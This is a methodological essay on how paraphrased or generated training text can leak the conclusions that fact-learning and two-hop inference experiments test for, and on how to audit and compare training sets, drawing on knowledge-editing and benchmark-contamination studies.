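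The results with longer documents fit this explanation. Accuracy held up when the researchers put sentences about the couple's heights and love of climbing between the two facts. It fell when they added other couples, reaching chance with ten of them, although the loss remained slightly better than for random answers. In a document that lists eleven marriages and then eleven birthplaces, Russ's name comes before eleven cities, which should weaken its link to the right one. This doesn't settle the matter, because a long list might also make it harder for the model to learn how to combine the facts.

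Either way, the comparison suggests that merged paraphrases can spoil an experiment. "Orla Venn directs the Halden Observatory, which stands in Brask" puts both facts in one sentence, so it gives the model what the same-document condition does. If a paraphraser merges facts like this, models that would otherwise score at chance can score above it. An experimenter who hasn't read the paraphrases would then report that the model combined two facts it had learned separately. We don't know how many merged sentences this would take, because in the same-document condition every document about a tested group contained both facts.

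Llama 3 8B could also answer some two-hop questions without fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, even with ten other groups of facts mixed in. The model that writes the paraphrases is usually stronger, so it could easily write out the conclusion if it were given both facts.

### One invented fact and one real one

Models did better when only one of the facts was new. Balesni and colleagues made 17 datasets of about 20 facts each, which link invented people to real things. One fact is that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and one two-hop question is who created her favourite programming language. The training data doesn't mention Martin Odersky, so the model has to know from pretraining that he created Scala.

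Llama 3 8B recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without a chain of thought, even though the researchers, for simplicity, gave each invented fact only one wording. They trained for 20 epochs at a carefully tuned learning rate.

The models failed earlier with 30 wordings but succeeded with one. Balesni and colleagues say, based on preliminary experiments, that paraphrases don't explain this difference, and neither does the learning rate or the number of epochs. They leave the cause to future work.

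They also argue that no shortcut could produce a score above chance in this experiment. But the 20% probably overstates how often the model made the inference. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, reran the benchmark with 1,380 questions. Llama-3-8B answered 17% correctly after fine-tuning, but it had answered 8% correctly before it saw any of the invented facts. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose only from 9% to 11%. A model that hasn't seen the facts can guess common answers, and it may also get hints from names. In one example from Balesni and colleagues, Hassan-Virtanen's country of birth is Finland, and Virtanen is a very common Finnish surname. Llama's gain of nine percentage points is still too large to dismiss as noise.

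### Two places for a new fact in a question

Shi mainly studies knowledge editing, which means changing a fact that a model already knows. One edit states that the creator of Hannibal Lecter is Spede Pasanen, who was in reality a Finnish comedian. This fact could appear in two kinds of two-hop question:

- "Who created the villain of *The Silence of the Lambs*?" The model already knows that the villain is Lecter. The answer is Spede Pasanen, the name that the edit trained it to produce.
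- "Which country does the creator of Hannibal Lecter come from?" Pasanen is now the bridge entity. The answer is Finland, which the edit doesn't mention.

A model could get the first question right just by producing Pasanen's name whenever a prompt is related to Lecter. Doing the same on the second question would give a wrong answer. Shi found that when edited models got a question of this kind wrong, they gave the name of the new bridge entity between 25% and 56% of the time. For example, after an edit made the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia, a fine-tuned model completed a sentence about the official language of her country with "Latvia".

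The standard score on MQuAKE, a benchmark for edited facts, mixes the two kinds of question. Of the 300 two-hop cases that Shi used to test Qwen2.5-7B, 241 have the newly written entity as their answer. A model that got only those 241 right would still score 80%.

### What generated reasoning data improved

This mixing matters most for methods that train on written-out reasoning. One of these, CaKE, has a language model write practice questions about each edited fact and trains the edited model on them so that it learns to reason with the fact. Shi compared CaKE with plain fine-tuning on the edited fact and six paraphrases of it. The last column of the table covers the 213 questions in which the new entity is only the bridge.

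| Model | Training text | Standard score | New entity is only the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Paraphrases | 71% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CaKE | 75% | 27% |
| Llama-3-8B | Paraphrases | 68% | 30% |
| Llama-3-8B | CaKE | 75% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | Paraphrases | 67% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | CaKE | 73% | 31% |

CaKE's reasoning data raises all three models' standard scores but makes no clear difference on the 213 questions. The 95% intervals extend about six points either side of each score in the last column, so CaKE may help or hurt a little on these questions. Before the edits, the models answered between 51% and 54% of the same questions correctly with the original facts.

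RippleEdits, another benchmark, separates the two kinds of question. When the new entity was the bridge, the three models scored 26–30% with paraphrases and 29–31% with CaKE. When it was the answer, they scored 76–80% with paraphrases, while CaKE reached 96% and 100% on the two Qwen models and made no difference on Llama. Each model had at most 40 questions of this second kind, so those scores are rough. Still, they fit Shi's conclusion that CaKE's gains come entirely from questions whose answer was already in its training text.

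While filtering answers out of the training text for another method, BRACE, Shi found that even the ordinary edits and paraphrases contained the answers to 31 of the 213 questions. For example, if the edit says that someone is a citizen of a certain country and the question asks for the continent, a paraphrase with the words "which Asian country" reveals the answer. Without these 31 questions, the score for paraphrase training drops from 30% to between 20% and 22%.

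We can work out from these averages that the models answered roughly 80% of the 31 questions correctly, compared with about 20% of the others. The 31 questions weren't much easier to begin with, since the unedited models had correctly answered about 60% of their original versions, compared with 50–53% for the rest. A few stray words like "Asian" seem to have raised these scores more than CaKE's practice questions did.

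Shi attributes CaKE's failure to the difference between outputting a name and processing it as input. Fine-tuning trains the model to output "Spede Pasanen". To get from him to Finland, however, the model needs its internal state at the words "the creator of Hannibal Lecter" to resemble its state when it processes text about Pasanen. Adding more reasoning text mostly gives the model more training in outputting answers. Balesni and colleagues similarly suspect that a model learns the bridge entity as the output of one fact and then can't use it as the input to another.

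Shi tested this by taking the model's state from a sentence such as "This is about Spede Pasanen" and inserting it at the words that describe the bridge. On one form of the questions, this raised the accuracy of edited Qwen2.5-7B models from between 21% and 28% to about 55%. Shi then developed a method called LEGIBLE, which adds a term to the training loss that pushes the model towards the right state. The three models trained this way answered 71%, 62% and 63% of the 213 questions correctly, and 57–66% when the 31 questions whose answers had leaked were excluded.

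LEGIBLE doesn't train on two-hop questions or on reasoning steps. If other researchers reproduce the result, it would show that models can often make these inferences when the training text doesn't state them. It would also mean that a low two-hop score after ordinary fine-tuning reflects how the model stored the fact more than whether it can reason.

### Adding inferences on purpose

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, deliberately add inferences to the training data, because models often reason better about text in their prompt than about text they were fine-tuned on. They put the training text in a model's prompt, have the model write down what follows from it, and fine-tune on the original text together with these inferences.

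They use two prompts. With the local prompt, they give the model one sentence at a time and ask for rephrasings and new statements that follow from it. This prompt includes the example "trillips are taller than zax" with three inferences, two of which start with the zax. With the global prompt, they give the model the whole training set and ask it to work through the consequences of one document and "state all consequences as explicitly as possible".

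Lampinen and colleagues tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on the invented celebrities from the reversal-curse experiments. After training on sentences that put a celebrity's name before the description, the model had to pick out the name from the description. Its accuracy was near zero with ordinary fine-tuning. With the added inferences, it did almost as well as it did with the whole dataset in its prompt, where its accuracy was close to perfect.

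Accuracy also improved on syllogisms made of nonsense words. One training document states that all glon are yomp and that all troff are glon, and the test is whether the model prefers "All troff are yomp" to other statements about troff and yomp. A generator that is prompted with both premises and lists everything that follows from them will write exactly that sentence.

By the definition used here, this training data is deliberately full of leaks. Lampinen and colleagues say that the reversals and syllogisms were implicit in the original data and that their method makes them explicit. They call the result better generalization, which is a fair description of the whole process, since no person supplied the conclusions. But the generator makes the inferences with the facts in its prompt, so the fine-tuned model can then answer from memory.

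Lampinen and colleagues also tested a model on a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, again replacing the real words with nonsense ones. After ordinary fine-tuning, without added inferences, the model did somewhat better than chance on reversals. They suggest that related facts gave it another route to the answer. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may be more likely to judge that eagles are a type of bird if it was also trained on the fact that eagles have wings. The training data doesn't state the conclusion, but the fact about wings is evidence for it. Background details in a paraphrase are usually harmless when a fact stands alone, like the one about Orla Venn, but they may not be when the fact belongs to a larger structure.

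### Implications, practice questions and relations

Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, compared paraphrases directly with texts that do more than restate the original. They wrote 75 short items of made-up but plausible news, each with five multiple-choice questions. In one item, mathematicians define the "addiplication" of *x* and *y* as (*x* + *y*) · *y*, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28.

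With the news in its prompt, each model wrote one of three kinds of training text for itself:

- paraphrases, with instructions to keep all the important information and output nothing else
- paragraphs about what the news implies
- questions about the news, which it then answered with its reasoning written out.

Every news item got 1,024 training conversations, whichever kind of text they contained. For Qwen2.5-14B, Park and colleagues describe the paraphrases as ineffective, while the other two kinds brought significant gains. The questions and answers worked best overall. On the mathematics and coding items, they brought the larger models close to the scores reached with the news in the prompt. The paraphrases failed even though the test let the models reason in writing before they answered, so the difficulty wasn't confined to silent inference.

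How much the practice questions leave to infer depends on the news item. Suppose the model generates a practice question about the addiplication of 2 and 5 and works out the answer, 35. After training on this, it still has to apply the rule to answer a test question about 3 and 4, unless it also practised on those numbers. A correct answer would show that it can follow a worked pattern with new numbers, but perhaps not that it could have used the definition alone. Another item says that Andres Patel has become the world's fastest man over 100 metres, and a test question asks who the fastest man is. Anyone writing practice questions about this item would include that one, so the model only has to remember the answer.

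Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, apply a similar idea to whole books and articles. Their method, EntiGraph, first has a language model list the people, places and concepts in a document. It then asks for a text about how two or three of them are related, and repeats this for every pair and every group of three. A document with *n* entities has

*n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 groups of three,

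so 20 entities would produce 190 texts about pairs and 1,140 about groups of three. A document about the observatory has only three entities: Orla Venn, the Halden Observatory and Brask. One of its three pairs is Venn and Brask, the two ends of the two-hop question. EntiGraph would therefore ask for a text about exactly the connection that the test expects the model to work out. The same goes for any two-hop question that starts and ends with entities on the list.

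This works well as a way of teaching. Yang and colleagues used EntiGraph to turn 265 books and articles into a collection of texts about 350 times as long, and continued the pretraining of Llama 3 8B on it. They then tested the model on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the originals. It gained 80% of the improvement it would have got from having the source documents available during the test. Training on repeated rephrasings of the documents instead soon stopped helping much. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, but the EntiGraph texts also spell out connections that readers of the originals would have to infer, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

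### Conclusions that come after the facts

A written-out conclusion may do less damage when the facts come just before it. When Park and colleagues put the news item at the start of each training conversation, followed by the same practice question and answer, the benefit almost disappeared. They think this is because the model could work out the answer from the news item, which left it little to learn. Similarly, Lampinen and colleagues found that their added inferences worked better when each sentence was a separate training example.

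This seems to conflict with Balesni and colleagues' finding that models do better when both facts are in one document. But a document might read, "Orla Venn directs the Halden Observatory. The observatory stands in Brask. So Venn works in Brask." By the third sentence, the model can copy the town's name from the second, so it has little need to link the town to Venn. In the second sentence, the town hasn't been named yet, so the model has to predict "Brask" from what it has stored, with Venn's name already in the text as a cue.

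If this is right, an experimenter who deletes the third sentence because it states the conclusion will leave in the more harmful sentence. The third sentence would be most harmful as a separate document, where the model can't copy the town's name from anywhere. None of these studies tested this directly.

### Teaching a model and testing it

Someone who wants a model to know a company's documents has good reason to write out the conclusions. Users need correct answers, and it doesn't matter to them whether the model worked out a conclusion when asked or a generator did so beforehand. Evidence from *New News* and EntiGraph suggests that strict paraphrases would be a poor choice for this purpose.

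The generator can make mistakes, so Yang and colleagues keep the source document in the prompt when they generate texts. The generator also can't write out everything, because the number of combinations grows quickly and users will ask questions that nobody anticipated. Even people who only want to teach a model therefore still have a reason to find out what it can infer unaided.

If the training text states a conclusion, the question it answers can't be used in that test, however useful the text would be for teaching. Conclusions about other facts don't have to rule out any questions, as long as the experimenter reports what the model has practised. The table shows what a correct two-hop answer can be evidence for, depending on the training text.

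| Text about the tested facts | Text about other facts | What a correct answer can show |
|---|---|---|
| The two facts in separate documents | Separate facts only | The model combined the facts without practice |
| The two facts in separate documents | Conclusions written out | The model applied a practised inference to new facts |
| The two facts in one document | Either | The model combined the facts or learned a direct link |
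| The conclusion written out | Either | The model may only have remembered the conclusion |

The first two rows still assume that the model couldn't have guessed the answer, which is why a score from before training is useful.

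## How can the training text be checked for the tested inference?

A correct answer is evidence of different things depending on whether the training text states the facts separately, combines them or states the conclusion. With a few hundred paraphrases, an experimenter can check this by reading them all. With many thousands, a program or another model has to do some of the checking, and each kind of check misses some leaks. The audit in the table applies the quick checks to all the text and leaves the slow reading until late.

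| Step | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Write down each target conclusion and the cue that asks for it | Conclusions for tests that someone adds later |
| Restrict what the generator sees and writes | Reversals, and facts the generator already knows |
| Search for forbidden names and orders | Nicknames, descriptions and other languages |
| Have a model judge each document | Text that trains an association without stating the conclusion |
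| Read a random sample of what remains | Rare leaks, and leaks that cluster in a few facts |
| Publish the text and the rejected documents | Anything that nobody looks for |

### Conclusions and cues

The cue is the part of a test question that should lead the model to the answer. For "Who directs the Halden Observatory?", the cue is the observatory and the answer is Orla Venn, so the experimenter has to look for text that mentions the observatory and then Venn. For the question about the town, the cue is Venn and the answer is Brask. In a multiple-choice test, the options are also cues.

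The chatbot study shows why it helps to do this for every question. Berglund and colleagues excluded any rewording that gave an example of the chatbot doing its task, so the training text for Pangolin contains no replies in German. But the chatbot Quokka has to answer everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest", so any full description of its task contains the correct answer to every test question.

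In a run that also included worked examples of other chatbots, the largest GPT-3 model scored 100% on Quokka's task and 0% on Pangolin's. Berglund and colleagues note that Quokka's task only requires a memorized phrase. It is one of seven tasks, so a perfect score on it adds 14 percentage points to the average, which was about 36% in that run. If the model did as well on Quokka's task in the run that averaged 17%, that task accounts for most of the average.

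Test questions can also reveal their own answers. When Berglund and colleagues repeated the experiment with other tasks, they excluded tasks whose test inputs contained information about the task description. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* used four-option questions about two sets of invented facts. For facts that mostly involved made-up names, accuracy rose from 34% to 96% as the model saw each fact more often. For facts about people with common first and last names, accuracy started at 60%, although guessing would give 25%. The researchers suspect contamination from real people or poor generation as the cause. Searching the added documents could not have revealed this problem, but an experimenter can catch such questions by putting them to a model that hasn't seen the facts.

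### Limiting what the generator can write

Fixed templates and separate documents, like those Balesni and colleagues used, prevent most leaks. The experimenter only has to check each template once, however many names go into it. If a language model writes the paraphrases, the nearest equivalent is to give it one fact per prompt.

Berglund and colleagues used this method, working on one chatbot's description at a time. They wrote five versions of the description by hand for each of ten chatbots, the seven tested and three others. In each request, they gave ChatGPT a random selection of the five versions. They repeated the requests until each chatbot had 300 descriptions, 3,000 in all, and added 150 worked examples for the three extra chatbots.

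Their filter for required phrases ensures that the fact is present, but it can't detect examples of the behaviour under test. "Pangolin speaks German and will greet you with 'Guten Tag!'" passes because it contains the word "German", even though the greeting is such an example. They checked the text manually to catch these. A person is well suited to this job because the examples differ for each chatbot, and might be a German sentence, a calling code or a pair of opposites. A language detector could have helped with Pangolin, but the one they used to grade answers made mistakes on text mostly in capital letters.

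Their two-hop test also required that no document containing an alias, such as the company name Latent, mention the task. The filter for the 2,000 alias documents again checked only for required phrases, so "Latent's Pangolin answers in German" would have passed. ChatGPT was unlikely to write that, because there was no need to mention German in the alias prompts, but a search for documents that contain both "Latent" and "German" would take seconds.

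For the observatory, an experimenter could keep this procedure but change the filter to accept only paraphrases of the first fact that mention Venn before the observatory and leave out Brask. The handwritten examples would have to follow the same rules, since the generator is likely to imitate them. Even then, a generator prompted with only one fact could add information about real people and places from its own training.

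### Searching for names and their order

For the two-hop question, a program can flag every document that contains both Venn and Brask. For the reversal question, it can flag every document that mentions the observatory before Venn. It should search whole documents because a pronoun can connect two sentences, as in "Orla Venn grew up in Tolm. Her observatory stands in Brask." It also needs a list of other forms of each name, such as "Dr Venn", "the Halden" and "Braskian".

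When the second fact is real, the answer has no reason to appear in the training text, so the search can be stricter. Shi used such a search when adapting BRACE. This method adds a description to the bridge entity wherever it appears, so that "Toyota" becomes "the Japanese automotive manufacturer Toyota", and also trains on known facts about the entity. The original BRACE descriptions had been checked for answers and contained none, but those answers were invented, so a description of the real world couldn't have revealed them. Shi's answers were real, and for a question whose answer was Asia, one generated description was "the East Asian island nation Taiwan".

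Shi therefore removed every description or added fact that contained the answer, another name for it or its word stem. Matching the stem catches "Asian", which a search for the whole word "Asia" would miss. But the filter would pass "the island nation off the coast of China", which identifies the continent just as clearly.

A larger gap was that Shi applied the filter only to the text that BRACE added. The benchmark's own edits and paraphrases already contained the answers to 31 questions, which the filter therefore couldn't remove. The search should cover the finished training set, including any text that came with a benchmark.

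Shi also checked for overlap in the cues. The LEGIBLE method trains on descriptions such as "the country of citizenship of" a person, and about a quarter of the test questions contained one of these descriptions word for word. Shi kept those questions and scored them separately. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 75% with the overlap and 69% without it. On the other two models, accuracy was almost the same, so familiar wording can't explain much of LEGIBLE's success. Scoring the overlapping questions separately is a good choice when overlap is common or its effect is unclear, and it doesn't require training the model again.

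In the cross-lingual study, the researchers generated the test questions separately and kept them out of the training data, so the model couldn't memorise them. But the documents and the questions come from the same seed sentence, so they're bound to share content, as a recall test requires. In an inference test, the shared content could include the conclusion, as it could with O'Neill and colleagues' separate calls, and only comparing the documents with the questions would show whether it does.

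### Why matching words isn't enough

Developers of large language models face a similar problem with benchmarks, the public test sets they use to compare models. If benchmark questions appear in the training data, the scores are too high. Developers usually check for this by searching for n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) that appear in both the benchmark and the training data. The GPT-3 paper, for example, counted a shared run of 13 words as contamination.

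*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a recent version of this search. The developers looked for 8-grams from 208 benchmarks in all their training data, giving rare 8-grams more weight and requiring a closer match for short items. They then removed the documents that matched the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. The highest rate of matching documents they found in any part of the data was 0.026%.

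An 8-gram search would be almost useless for the observatory example. The question "In which town is the observatory that Orla Venn directs?" and the sentence "The observatory that Orla Venn directs is in Brask" share a run of only six words, so the search would miss the sentence even though it states the target conclusion outright. It would also miss "Orla Venn works in Brask", which has only five words.

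Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed how much training on reworded test items can raise a model's score on the originals. They had a strong language model reword each item, kept only the rewordings that a contamination check failed to flag, and trained smaller models on them.

| Benchmark | Model | Before | After training on reworded items |
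|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (programming problems) | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

Translation worked too. After training on the MMLU questions and options in Chinese, Llama 2 13B scored 80.9%. A search for English words would find nothing in that text. Searching for names wouldn't help much in the cross-lingual study either, because the researchers spelled each invented name in each language's script.

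The only rewordings in this experiment's training data were ones that had escaped a check, so the results don't show how many ordinary rewordings a filter would catch. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) provides better evidence. Its researchers searched the Olmo models' training data for semantic duplicates, which are documents equivalent in meaning to a test item. They then ran published decontamination methods on the duplicates they had confirmed, and the methods removed few of them.

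They also found that duplicates were rare in the training data as a whole, yet most test items had at least one. Much of a test can therefore be contaminated even when the rate per document is low, like the 0.026% in *K2-Horizon*. An audit should report how many test questions were leaked as well as how many documents contain a leak.

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues for an even broader definition of contamination that includes fragments of solutions, discussions of a problem and synthetic data that hints at the answer. This definition is close to what a fact-learning experiment needs, because a leak rarely looks like the test question.

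### Using a model as a judge

An alternative to matching words is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of texts. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists, but it is hard to decide how similar a training sentence must be to the tested conclusion to count as stating it. Yang and colleagues had difficulty using embeddings to separate a reworded history question from other questions on the same subject. The problem would be worse with paraphrases, since every sentence about Venn and her observatory resembles the target conclusion.

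Yang and colleagues therefore used embeddings only to find the training items most similar to each test item. They then had a strong model, such as GPT-4, label each pair "True" if the training item might be a rewording of the test item. With this method they found 8–18% of HumanEval's problems in samples from large pretraining collections, and 12.8% in CodeAlpaca, a dataset that a GPT model had written. Nobody had asked the model for HumanEval problems, so a generator can evidently reproduce test content without being prompted to do so.

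The judge can find only matches that are on the shortlist. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reviewed only 100 close matches per test item, so its counts of duplicates are lower bounds. Most fact-learning experiments are small enough for the judge to check every document without a shortlist. If there are 3,000 documents and each concerns a fact with two target conclusions, the judge has to make 6,000 comparisons.

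The judge should be asked whether someone who knew ordinary facts about the world, but nothing about Venn, could work out the target conclusion from the document. A judge that looks only for reworded questions could correctly pass "Orla Venn directs the Halden Observatory in Brask", because that sentence doesn't reword the question about the town. The judge should see one document at a time. If it saw both facts, it would always find that they entail the conclusion, because the experimenter chose them to do so.

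The name search looks only for full names, and the judge is asked only whether the document entails the conclusion. Even a judge that always answers this question correctly will miss some leaks. The table shows which checks should catch each of four sentences.

| Sentence | Test it could spoil | 8-gram search | Name search | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The observatory that Orla Venn directs is in Brask" | Two-hop | misses | catches | catches |
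| "The Halden's director is a Dr Venn" | Reversal | misses | misses | catches |
| "Orla Venn has never liked the winters in Brask" | Two-hop | misses | catches | may miss |
| "Dr Venn took the last train home to Brask" | Two-hop | misses | misses | may miss |

The last two sentences both put Brask after Venn's name, which trains the association that the question needs, even though neither says where the observatory is. Zhang and colleagues' results with negated prompts suggest that even a sentence denying the conclusion could train this association. It therefore makes sense to include surnames in the search and to discard any document that either the search or the judge flags.

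Judges also make plain mistakes. Berglund and colleagues used ChatGPT to grade the chatbot Albatross, whose task is to answer questions incorrectly. The grader had to decide whether each answer was false, and its prompt included six graded examples. After training without paraphrases, the average score across seven tasks rose from 2% to at most 6%, which they attribute to noise in this grader. If they're right, the score on Albatross alone rose by up to 28 points. This shows that a judge can be far off on a task that looks simple, though it doesn't give an error rate for audits, because finding a leak is a different task from judging whether an answer is false.

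An experimenter can measure a judge's recall, the share of leaks it catches, by planting known leaks of different kinds in the documents. If the judge flags 80 of 100 planted leaks, its recall is about 80%. The planted leaks have to be as subtle as the real ones. The experimenter can use the procedure that Yang and colleagues used to evade filters, rewording each leak until the name search no longer finds it. Calculating recall separately for each kind of leak is also useful, because a judge might catch every stated conclusion but no merged sentences, and an average would hide that.

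False alarms matter less. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of 3,000 clean documents, the experimenter loses 60 paraphrases and can generate more.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose that 3,000 paraphrases remain after the search and the judge, and that a person reads 300 of them at random and finds no leaks. If a share *p* of the documents leak, the chance of finding none in the sample is about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest leak rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

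*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If a reader checks a random sample of 300 of the 3,000 documents and finds no leaks, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is about 1%, so about 30 leaks could remain in the full set. An exact calculation, which accounts for never reading the same document twice, gives 28. There may be no leaks, but a sample can't establish that. For other sample sizes with no leaks found, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of documents read.

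Sampling can't practically rule out every leak. If only one of the 3,000 documents contains a leak, a reader has to check 2,850 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it, which is almost as much work as reading them all.

Finding no cases in a small sample can be weak evidence that there are none. To check whether their models recited a chatbot's description before answering, Berglund and colleagues read ten answers for each of seven chatbots and found no cases. For any one chatbot, that result is compatible with a recitation rate of up to 26%. For all seven together, the 70 answers lower the bound to about 4%.

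The same thing happens with facts. Suppose the 3,000 paraphrases cover ten facts, with 300 for each. A random sample of 300 includes about 30 paraphrases of any one fact, and if none of those leak, as many as 27 of that fact's 300 still could. Since leaks tend to come from particular prompts or replies, they could easily all concern the same fact. The overall bound of 1% would still be correct, but the test question about that fact could be worthless. An experimenter who wants to rely on each question has to read more paraphrases of each fact, or at least a few from every one of the generator's replies.

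In a very large dataset, even a low leak rate can mean many leaks. The cross-lingual study has 2,048 facts with 200 to 300 documents each, or about 410,000 to 614,000 documents per language. If someone reused the documents in one language for an inference test and found no leaks in a sample of 300, the upper bound on the leak rate would again be 1%. Even with the smaller total, as many as 4,100 documents could still contain leaks.

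These figures assume that the reader notices every leak. If a judge with recall *r* checks the sample instead, it finds leaks at a rate of only *rp*, so the bound becomes

*p* ≈ 0.0099 / *r*.

The judge's recall matters in a different way if it checks all 3,000 documents. Suppose it flags some of them, and a person confirms that *F* of these really are leaks. The estimated total is *F*/*r*, so the number still in the data is

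*F*/*r* − *F* = *F*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

The table applies both formulas, with 40 confirmed leaks in the last column.

| Judge's recall | Leaks that could remain after a clean sample of 300 | Leaks that probably remain after the judge finds 40 in all 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 0 |
| 90% | 33 | 4 |
| 80% | 37 | 10 |
| 50% | 60 | 40 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because one gives an upper bound and the other a best estimate. Both rely on the judge's recall being the same for real leaks as for planted ones. If the generator has produced a kind of leak that nobody thought to plant, the judge's recall for it could be zero, and the formulas would not account for that. This is the main reason for a person to read a sample of the documents the judge has passed.

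If the reader finds a leak, the experimenter should delete that document, work out why the search and the judge missed it, add a rule that catches others like it, and run the rule on all the text. The reader then has to check a new sample, because the rule was designed to clean up the old one.

### Publishing the text

Other researchers may think of a leak that the experimenter didn't, or want to use the same data for a different test, with different conclusions that the training text must not state. To check for these, they need the training documents, the test questions and the generation prompts. The researchers in the cross-lingual study released their seed facts, documents and questions in all three languages, and the code that generated them. The developers of K2-Horizon recorded the file and line of the training document for each match, which would also make a smaller audit easy to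 repeat.

Rejected documents are worth publishing too, because they show how often and in what way the generator leaked. If the search removed five of 3,000 paraphrases for mentioning Brask, a few subtler leaks may have survived. If it removed 500, the prompt probably caused the leaks, and rewriting it and starting again would be safer than relying on the filter.

Later models may be trained on the published files. A model whose pretraining data included the facts about Orla Venn and Brask can answer the two-hop question without inferring anything, even if the fine-tuning text doesn't contain the inference. Anyone who reuses the data with a newer model should therefore replace the invented names, which is easy if the published code can generate new ones.

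## Which training comparisons separate varied wording from added content?

An audit can find leaks in the training text but can't measure how much they contributed to a score. That requires training the same model on different versions of the text and comparing the results. O'Neill and colleagues did this with their invented facts, including the one about Zorvathine, the metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C.

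### One sentence or 24 examples

One experiment trained Qwen3 models on one fact at a time. In one condition, the model saw the same sentence repeatedly in two fixed formats. In the other, it saw 24 varied examples, which mixed rewordings of the fact with questions, consequences and contrasts. Both versions of the model then answered the same new questions, some of which required stating the fact and others using it.

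Lenient accuracy counts an answer as correct even if it merely states the fact. It was 26–28 percentage points higher than strict accuracy after training on the repeated sentence, but only 3–4 points higher after training on varied examples. The results were similar for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and for the smaller model they held whether the researchers updated all the weights or used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Varied examples also led to higher strict accuracy on the questions that required the model to use the fact, so the model did give better answers.

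This comparison can't separate the effect of varied wording from that of added content, because the varied examples have both. O'Neill and colleagues therefore ran two controls. They first extended training on the repeated sentence from 24 steps to 192, in a single run. The model still did well when asked for the fact, but did not consistently improve on questions that required using it.

The second control also lasted 192 steps, but the researchers replaced the repeated sentence with 24 different prompts that only asked for the fact or restated it. The gap fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points, averaged over 32 facts and three random seeds. They conclude that varied wording helps a model use a fact flexibly even if the training text contains no worked applications.

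### What a smaller gap can mean

The gap between lenient and strict accuracy can shrink without the model answering more questions correctly. Suppose lenient accuracy is 80% and strict accuracy is 53%, a gap of 27 points. If strict accuracy rises to 75%, the gap falls to 5 points and the model has become much better at using the fact. But the gap also falls to 5 points if lenient accuracy drops to 58% and strict accuracy stays the same. O'Neill and colleagues report the gap but not the strict accuracy for the control with recall and restatement prompts.

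A drop in lenient accuracy is plausible. A model trained on one sentence may recite it in reply to any question about Zorvathine, which is enough to pass lenient grading. Training on varied prompts could make it do this less often. If the model then replied that a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, and didn't mention the fact, it would fail both standards, and the gap between lenient and strict accuracy would shrink. Strict accuracy rose with the full set of varied examples, so it probably rose here too, but the gap alone doesn't show this.

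A model trained on one sentence may also have learned to stop after it. Breaking that habit could raise strict accuracy without improving the model's ability to combine facts internally, because the models wrote free-form answers and could state the fact first, then draw the conclusion from it.

The restricted prompts could also have contained some of the tested answers, and O'Neill and colleagues report no check for this. For example, the answer to the test question about how to make solid Zorvathine liquid is to cool it below −10 °C. An accurate paraphrase of the fact, such as "Solid Zorvathine turns liquid if you cool it below −10 °C", already gives that answer. The vessel question is a better test because it requires knowing how cold liquid nitrogen is. Strict accuracy on such questions after training on the restricted prompts would be much more informative than the overall gap.

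### Varied text about other facts

Another experiment by O'Neill and colleagues found a benefit from varied examples that leaks are very unlikely to explain. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model on twenty facts in sequence, then asked it about the first 19. Strict accuracy was 1% when every fact was taught with a repeated sentence and 46% when every fact was taught with varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

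They then trained the model on one original fact followed by ten others, and chose the type of text separately for the original fact and the later ones. The table shows strict accuracy on the original fact after all this training.

| Text about the original fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varied text about the later facts raised accuracy on the original fact by about 38 points. Varying the examples of the original fact itself made no clear difference.

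The later text seems to have mattered mostly because repetition did more damage. At the end of the twenty-fact sequence, the model answered every question wrong about some of the facts taught by repetition. In 69% of those wrong answers, it gave content from a fact it had learned later. O'Neill and colleagues note that 24 steps on one repeated sentence change the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples, and that they didn't control for this. Part of paraphrasing's advantage may therefore come from smaller updates.

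Varied prompts alone didn't produce the whole benefit. In other runs, the researchers kept the varied prompts but trained the model to imitate a copy of itself that had the fact in its prompt. The trained model answered 13–31% of the questions about earlier facts correctly, compared with 46% when it trained on the written answers. Both the answers and the training method changed, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

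### Four training sets of equal size

For the observatory experiment, a fuller comparison would use many pairs of facts like the two about Orla Venn and train a separate copy of the model on each of four sets:

- one sentence per fact, repeated
- strict paraphrases
- unrestricted paraphrases
- strict paraphrases, with a known number replaced by planted leaks.

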